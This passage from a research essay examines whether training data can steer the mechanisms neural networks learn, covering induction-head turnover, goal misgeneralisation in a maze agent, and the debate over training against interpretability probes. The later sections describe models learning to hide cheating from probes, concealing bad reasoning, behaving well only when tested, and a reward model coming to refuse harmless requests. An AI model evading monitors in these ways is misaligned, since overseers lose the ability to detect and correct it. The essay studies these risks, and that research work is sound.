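
If φ = ψ in every neuron, the layer encodes the sum of the two points on the circle, which is where the pizza algorithm starts. Across hundreds of networks, φ and ψ were usually close with both ordinary and constant attention. They were close even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Networks without attention that received the two numbers side by side kept φ and ψ independent, which preserves more information about each number. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the pizza form as a simplified projection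 of the form with independent φ and ψ.

In the new measurements, the two kinds of network look much more alike than the original paper suggested. However, Zhong and colleagues' two example networks did differ in how strongly their outputs depended on a − b. They scored 0.17 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no dependence. Whether this makes them different algorithms depends on how detailed a description of an algorithm one uses. Someone trying to steer training should use a description detailed enough to predict the behaviour they care about.

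### One algorithm, different neurons

Data can affect the implementation even when the algorithm stays the same. In LeDoux's experiment, the sorted order determined which frequency was strongest, though the same general algorithm would have worked with another frequency.

The learning rule can affect the implementation as well. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, kept the data fixed and varied how training computes a signal for each neuron and turns it into weight changes. Every rule that led to a general solution for modular addition produced the same wave-based algorithm, but the number of neurons involved varied. If aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

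(Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

The number of effective neurons is 256 if 256 neurons have equal outgoing weights, and 128 if half have none and the rest have equal weights. Standard training with the Adam optimiser gave about 154 effective neurons out of 256. When Sager and colleagues made the training signals equally strong for every neuron, the figure rose to about 254, while test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. The random seed had little effect on either number.

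Networks with the same algorithm can also respond differently to damage and further training, depending on how they implement it. Those that spread the computation over more neurons were less affected when the researchers deleted some of those neurons, but those that concentrated it learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had barely used.

### Turnover among induction heads

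Induction heads are the best evidence that language models converge on the same mechanisms, because researchers have found them in models of many sizes and from several developers. But the heads that make up a model's induction circuit can change while the circuit remains.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three language models that each use about one billion weights per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. As with the prefix-matching score, Xu used random tokens to measure how much each head attended to the token that induction should copy. A head counted as part of the circuit if that attention was at least 50 times its average attention to other positions.

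All three models had induction heads early in training. Xu compared the first heads to pass the threshold with those above it at the end, dividing the number of heads in both groups by the number in either. This overlap was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. The final circuits had only three or four heads, so a single head changes the overlap a lot. OLMo's overlap was low only because more heads joined later, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost some of their early heads. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline attention to 3 times and 1 time.

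A head that loses the attention pattern may still help with copying. In Pythia, removing the heads that later faded lowered copying accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did no harm at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, which mostly attend to the first token whatever the text. In OLMoE, removing the faded heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end. The strongest two had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which is a step in induction. Final accuracy on this artificial test was only about 4% to 5%, so Xu compared the results with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. Each model was trained only once, so different heads might fade in other runs.

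An intervention aimed at particular heads could therefore miss the circuit. A response matrix measured at the end of training describes the heads that copy at that point, but different heads may copy earlier in training or under a new seed. Targeting a function, such as copying accuracy, or a measure that covers every head would be safer. Wang and Murfet's token weights partly avoid the problem, because extra weight on repeated text encourages copying in whichever heads can learn it. Online patterning would have to identify the relevant heads again at each checkpoint. Attention scores alone would miss heads that help with induction in other ways. One head in OLMoE never had the induction pattern, but removing it caused a drop of 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in its layer.

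### How control can fail even if data matter

Suppressing one mechanism may lead another to take over. Suppose two mechanisms contribute amounts a and b to an output that should equal 1, so the loss is ½(1 − a − b)². With a penalty on a alone, training can reach a = 0 and b = 1, where the output still equals 1 and the loss is zero. Similarly, when Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, their model learned to copy through neighbouring positions.

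Changing the data can avoid this problem by removing the benefit of the function itself. With Hapax, for example, no copying mechanism can reduce the loss by predicting the excluded tokens. The problem returns when a trainer wants to keep the function but change how the network performs it. For instance, a reward model still has to score quality, so if it can't use length, it may use another cue that correlates with length, such as the number of headings.

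The wanted mechanism may also cost too much loss. Suppose that on ordinary data its average loss is higher than its rival's by g, but on some special examples it is lower by m. If the special examples make up a share h of the training data, the wanted mechanism has the lower overall loss only if

h > g / (g + m)

With g = 0.02, about 4% of the data is enough when m = 0.5, but more than half is needed when m = 0.02. If no available example favours the wanted mechanism, reweighting can't give it the lower loss, though lower complexity might still favour it.

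g is large for copying, judging by how much Hapax raised the validation loss. If Şahin and colleagues had then returned to the ordinary loss, training would have pushed the model strongly towards learning to copy.

### A test for claims of control

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, raise a worry that is almost the opposite of convergence. They argue that training is a complex system, so sensitive to its starting point and its data that researchers often can't anticipate the effects of their choices. They illustrate this sensitivity with the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which after ten steps gives about 0.53 when x starts at 0.51, but about 0.996 when x starts at 0.52. Their evidence about initial weights mostly concerns the distribution the weights are drawn from, so it doesn't establish that individual seeds lead to different mechanisms.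 But if training is this sensitive, an apparent effect of the data could be an accident of one run.

Before claiming that data controlled a mechanism, researchers should therefore show that the shift in the mechanism is larger than the variation between seeds and that it persists after further training on ordinary data.

If a measure of the mechanism has a standard deviation of s between seeds, the difference between the averages of two groups of n networks has a standard error of s√(2/n), or about 0.7s with four networks in each group. A shift of 2s would probably stand out. That would establish an average effect, but a developer who can do only one large training run needs the shift to be large compared with s itself.

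Developers often train a network in several stages, so it matters whether a mechanism survives further training. If it fades when the special data stop, the intervention would have to be permanent. The comparison networks should train for the same total time. Researchers should measure the mechanism's function as well as individual attention heads, because heads can change roles even without an intervention.

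| Experiment | Larger than the variation between seeds? | Survives ordinary data? |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, center-embedded sentences | Yes with unmixed data; some mixtures led to both rules | Not tested |
| Şahin and colleagues, Hapax | Yes, over three seeds | Not tested |
| Wang and Murfet, induction circuit | Probably, with four networks per condition | Not tested |
| Wang and Murfet, almost nested strings | Yes, all 100 networks learned to count | Not tested |
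| Wang and Murfet, almost equal strings | On average, but not reliably in a single run | Not tested |
| LeDoux, repeated sorted order | Yes for the strongest frequency, over six seeds | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues, early extra weight on repeats | Unknown, with one set of initial weights | Yes, for at least 13,500 steps |
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues, special opening | Unknown at full length, with one run per condition | No for the circuit's advantage; yes for a small gain in perplexity |
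| Wang and colleagues, reward model | Yes over five seeds, but only for behaviour | Not tested |

Chen, Luo and Pan's experiment also fails the second condition, because it changed when the induction heads formed but had little effect on their final scores.

Bruijns and colleagues came closest to meeting both conditions. Across many seeds, their shifting mixture of two copying tasks produced a different circuit than the constant mixture did. The shifting mixture changed gradually and ended with equal shares of the two tasks, so it is unclear how long the new circuit would last on an even mixture. In their experiment with personal profiles, the effects of the schedules outlasted a final phase of identical data.

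The missing tests would take little compute for the smallest models. Wang and Murfet could continue training their networks with suppressed induction circuits on ordinary text for much longer than induction heads normally take to form, and the heads would probably appear. A network that had learned the nesting rule for brackets might be more likely to keep that rule if it were trained on the original strings again, because both rules fit those strings and there would be little pressure to switch.

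## Can one specify the wanted structure and trust a measurement used to steer training?

Even if changing the data could reliably produce a chosen structure, and the structure lasted, someone would still have to specify which structure they want. They would also have to know that their measurement of it still means the same thing in the retrained network. Both requirements are hard to meet when the goal is to make AI systems safer, which Wang and Murfet hope patterning will eventually help to do.

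### Why training may settle on the wrong goal

Part of their case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its regret is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended singular learning theory to this setting, with regret in place of loss. As with loss, the posterior can favour a simpler policy with higher regret until n / log n reaches Δ/δ, where n is now the number of episodes, δ the gap in regret and Δ the gap in complexity.

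The test used a simulated mouse in a grid of 11 × 11 open cells. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the reward shrinks by 2% with each extra step. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest.

The agents typically went through three policies. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then they headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret dropped sharply and estimated complexity rose. The average complexity estimates over 25 networks were about 28, 126 and 329 for the three policies. An agent that stopped training at the second stage would be good at getting to the corner, which is an example of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues a goal its designer didn't want.

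The formula gives a rough estimate of when the posterior should shift away from the corner policy. When the cheese is in a random cell, this policy misses it about 71% of the time, which gives a regret of about 0.37 over all episodes. With a complexity gap of about 200, the predicted switch comes at about 4,600 episodes. Doubling every reward would double the regret without changing the complexity, and would move the predicted switch to about 2,100 episodes. Because the units of reward are arbitrary, I would trust the theory's prediction about the order of the stages more than any prediction about their timing.

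Elliott and colleagues say that the relation between their posterior and SGD remains open. For a policy that isn't optimal, such as heading for the corner, the formula needs an extra condition that must be checked. An agent might also learn to go up and left first because early rewards reinforce that most strongly, much as the linear network in Lee and colleagues' experiment learned the broadest distinctions first.

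The placement of the cheese during training still affected what the agent learned. If the cheese is always in the corner, seeking the cheese and seeking the corner both have zero regret, and the agent learns to seek the corner. Placing it randomly in every episode removes any reason to prefer the corner. With random placement in 70% of episodes and a reward that shrank by only 1% per step, agents skipped the corner-seeking stage. Anyone who knows about the problem can fix it by placing the cheese randomly in more episodes.

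Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to less tractable cases. A reward model might score long answers higher because "longer is better" is simpler to represent than real quality. An agent trained on many tasks might learn to acquire resources in all of them, because one general habit is simpler than many tailored policies. The second suggestion is more speculative. Acquiring resources takes different steps in different tasks, so a policy that does it everywhere may not be simple, and Elliott and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of such a policy.

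### Turning a wish into a target

If a bad solution persists because it is simple, one remedy is to make it more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest finding the training examples that most affect the complexity of the unwanted solution relative to the wanted one. For the mouse, these might be particular starting positions. They did this in the bracket experiment, but only one of the two datasets raised the complexity it was meant to raise.

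They also propose constraints on how a network's parts respond to data. One example is that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". Another is that the network's computations shouldn't differ much between two given kinds of input, perhaps safety tests and ordinary use.

Such a constraint doesn't fit directly into the patterning equation, whose targets are changes in averages, whereas a response is a covariance. If φ is the observable for a component and f is the loss on the deception examples minus the overall loss, then a small change in their covariance is

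d Cov(φ, f) = d⟨φf⟩ − ⟨φ⟩ d⟨f⟩ − ⟨f⟩ d⟨φ⟩

One could therefore add f and the product φf to the list of observables and choose a target that makes the covariance zero. This requires estimating how the product responds to each training example, which will usually take more samples than estimating the response of φ alone.

Deciding what the constraint should require is harder. Suppose that a component's response is +2 to lies that characters tell in novels and −2 to lies that an assistant tells a user. Its average response to deception is zero, so it satisfies the constraint even though it responds to both kinds of lie. Requiring a zero response to every example would prevent this, but it would also rule out components that help the model follow a novel or recognise a fraudulent email. We want a model that understands deception but doesn't practise it, and a response to deceptive text could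 come from either the understanding or the practice.

### What one has to know already

Researchers need an example of an unwanted structure to target it. For the brackets, they had networks that followed each rule, and for the mouse, an early checkpoint would supply the corner policy. A developer worried about deception may have no deceptive model to measure. The developer could train one on purpose, but it may deceive by a different mechanism from a model that learned to deceive unprompted.

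They also need to recognise the example. As with the brackets, that requires inputs on which the two solutions disagree, and anyone who has such inputs can usually just train on them. Patterning would be most useful where such training isn't possible, for instance if a model behaves well whenever it can tell it is being tested. But bad examples are also hardest to identify in those cases.

Finally, the structure has to cause the behaviour. To test a component that responds to deceptive text, researchers would have to disable it and check whether the model deceives less and whether it also gets worse at spotting lies. General theory is little help here because, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, the connection between internal structure and generalisation still needs mathematical clarification.

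Wang and Murfet think specifying structure may still be easier than specifying good behaviour through training data alone. They suggest studying known cases of misalignment, recording how the networks' responses differ from normal, and turning those differences into constraints. This seems a sensible way to start, but the constraints would cover only failures that somebody had caught. Wang and Murfet call these applications "prospective", and the reward-model experiment is a reason for caution. Its targets were only benchmark losses, which are much easier to specify than the absence of deception, yet a coarse target still taught the model to favour refusing harmless requests.

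### The dispute over training on internal measurements

Even a well-chosen target needs a reliable measurement. Critics of using interpretability in training fear that a network will learn to satisfy the measurement while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, put the objection in 2022 as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this use of interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique", because developers need the same tools to detect misbehaviour.

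A small model shows how this could happen. Let b be how much the network cheats and a how visibly the cheating registers on a probe, which is a simple detector that reads the network's internal signals. Cheating earns r per unit, and the penalty is k times the probe's reading, so the loss is

−rb + kab

Training can lower the penalty by reducing either a or b. If k is large, both may fall at first. But once a is below r/k, more cheating again lowers the loss, which is lowest when a = 0 and the network cheats as much as possible.

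The argument intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. The essay, by Thomas McGrath, imagines training a model on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. By default, the model would get better at arithmetic and also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to split each weight update into labelled features, keep those for arithmetic and discard those for pirate speech. The essay cites patterning as one of its inspirations.

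McGrath accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that simply deleting the pirate direction from each update fails because the model finds another way to represent the style. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop" (the calculation that produces the updates). Its main example is a project to reduce hallucinations (made-up claims), in which a probe supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't lower the probe's score by rearranging its own internal signals. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. According to Goodfire, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

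This is encouraging, but the headline result overstates how much the model itself changed. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports 58% fewer hallucinations when the system generates 32 candidates and picks the best. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from the model hallucinating less, while 35 came from putting corrections and retractions into the response as the model wrote it, and 13 from those interventions resolving errors. A model also has less reward to gain from hiding a hallucination than from hiding an effective way to cheat, so the result is weaker evidence about hidden cheating, the case that worries critics most.

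### Which uses put the most pressure on a measurement

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objects to treating all these methods alike. All training pushes a model towards some proxy for good behaviour, and whether internal proxies are worse than external ones is an empirical question. Nanda expects the methods to work best when a model could do the task equally well in a wanted or an unwanted way, because the intervention then only has to favour the wanted one. If cheating is the only way to do well, training will keep pushing the model to get around the intervention.

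Critics replied in the comments that developers need at least one detector that is never used in training. If a model trained against its internals stops looking bad, it may only have learned to hide the problem. OpenAI had already found that penalising bad thoughts in a model's written reasoning can teach it to conceal them. One commenter expected AI companies to assume that a useful method causes no hiding until proven otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that training which makes one unreliable needn't do the same to the others.

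*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by Steven Byrnes (2026), agrees with the critics about current language models but argues that the danger depends on what the reward can change. In Byrnes's account of the brain, rewards change a person's desires but don't directly change the beliefs that trigger those rewards, so nothing pushes the beliefs to become unreadable. Language models have no such division. Byrnes concedes that if an agent happens on a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will reinforce it.

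*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) is more optimistic about using a probe's score as a reward without passing gradients through the probe. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task and cheats in half of them, and the probe catches 99% of the cheating with no false alarms. Only 5 of the 505 attempts that pass are hidden cheats, so training mostly reinforces honesty in that round. But if hidden cheats also score better on the task, and each round raises the ratio of hidden cheats to honest attempts by 10%, hidden cheats will outnumber honest attempts after 49 rounds. An accurate probe therefore delays this outcome, and the length of the delay depends on how much cheating improves the task score.

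The same essay ranks the methods by how much they undermine the measurement. The first three rows below follow its ranking, and the last row adds one-off patterning for comparison.

| Use of the measurement | How the measurement could fail |
|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss, with gradients through the probe | Training directly shifts the signals that the probe reads |
| Reward from a probe on the model in training | Training reinforces cheating that the probe happens to miss |
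| Reward from a probe on a frozen copy | Training reinforces text that misleads the copy |
| Data chosen once, before retraining | The chosen data move the measurement more than the structure |

### Choosing data once and tuning the target

In one-off patterning, the retrained network minimises an ordinary loss on reweighted data and never receives a signal from the measurement, so training does not reward it for hiding a structure. One commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* proposes something similar for reinforcement learning. Developers would watch a measure of cheating, stop training when it rises, find and repair the tasks that the model has learned to exploit, and resume from an earlier checkpoint. The model could still end up cheating undetectably, but only by chance, because no reward would have favoured hiding.

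However, the choice of data can itself exploit errors in the measurement. Suppose that extra weight on example j changes the structure by sⱼ and changes the measurement by sⱼ + eⱼ, where eⱼ is an unrelated effect on the measurement alone, and that both average zero over the examples. Researchers see only the sum, so patterning gives the example extra weight in proportion to it. The share of the measured improvement that is real is then about

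Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(e))

If training examples vary as much in their effect on the measurement's error as in their effect on the structure itself, half of the measured improvement is not real. This is milder than the failure critics describe, because the structure still moves in the right direction. But the calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true effects. If the examples that best hide an unwanted structure from the measurement also strengthen it, the measurement could improve while the structure gets worse.

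Repeated rounds of tuning add to the problem. If researchers try ten equally good targets, and chance moves each score by about one point, the best will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With 100 targets, it will look about 2.5 points better. Fresh seeds would remove this error, but not a lasting mismatch between the benchmark and what people want. Each further round of tuning is another chance to select for that mismatch.

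Online patterning would go further by repeating the measurement on the same network. Nanda worries about a similar practice, periodically retraining a probe during training. A new probe may still read a model that has learned to evade a frozen one, but repeatedly retraining the probe pushes the model to become unreadable by any probe of that kind. One commenter doubted this, arguing that a model that has shifted its signals in a way a new probe can follow may well keep doing so. Online patterning should put less pressure on the network than a retrained probe does, because the measurement would affect only the choice of data.

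Goodfire suggests guiding training with interpretability tools that need little compute, and testing the finished model with different tools that are slower and more thorough. McGrath calls the conflict between these two uses "a real tension" and describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical. The two sets of tools may also share assumptions about how networks represent information, in which case both sets could miss the same problem.

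The induction experiment used prefix-matching scores as the separate test. For deception, it isn't clear what the separate test would be, and Nanda doubts that any current lie detector is reliable enough.
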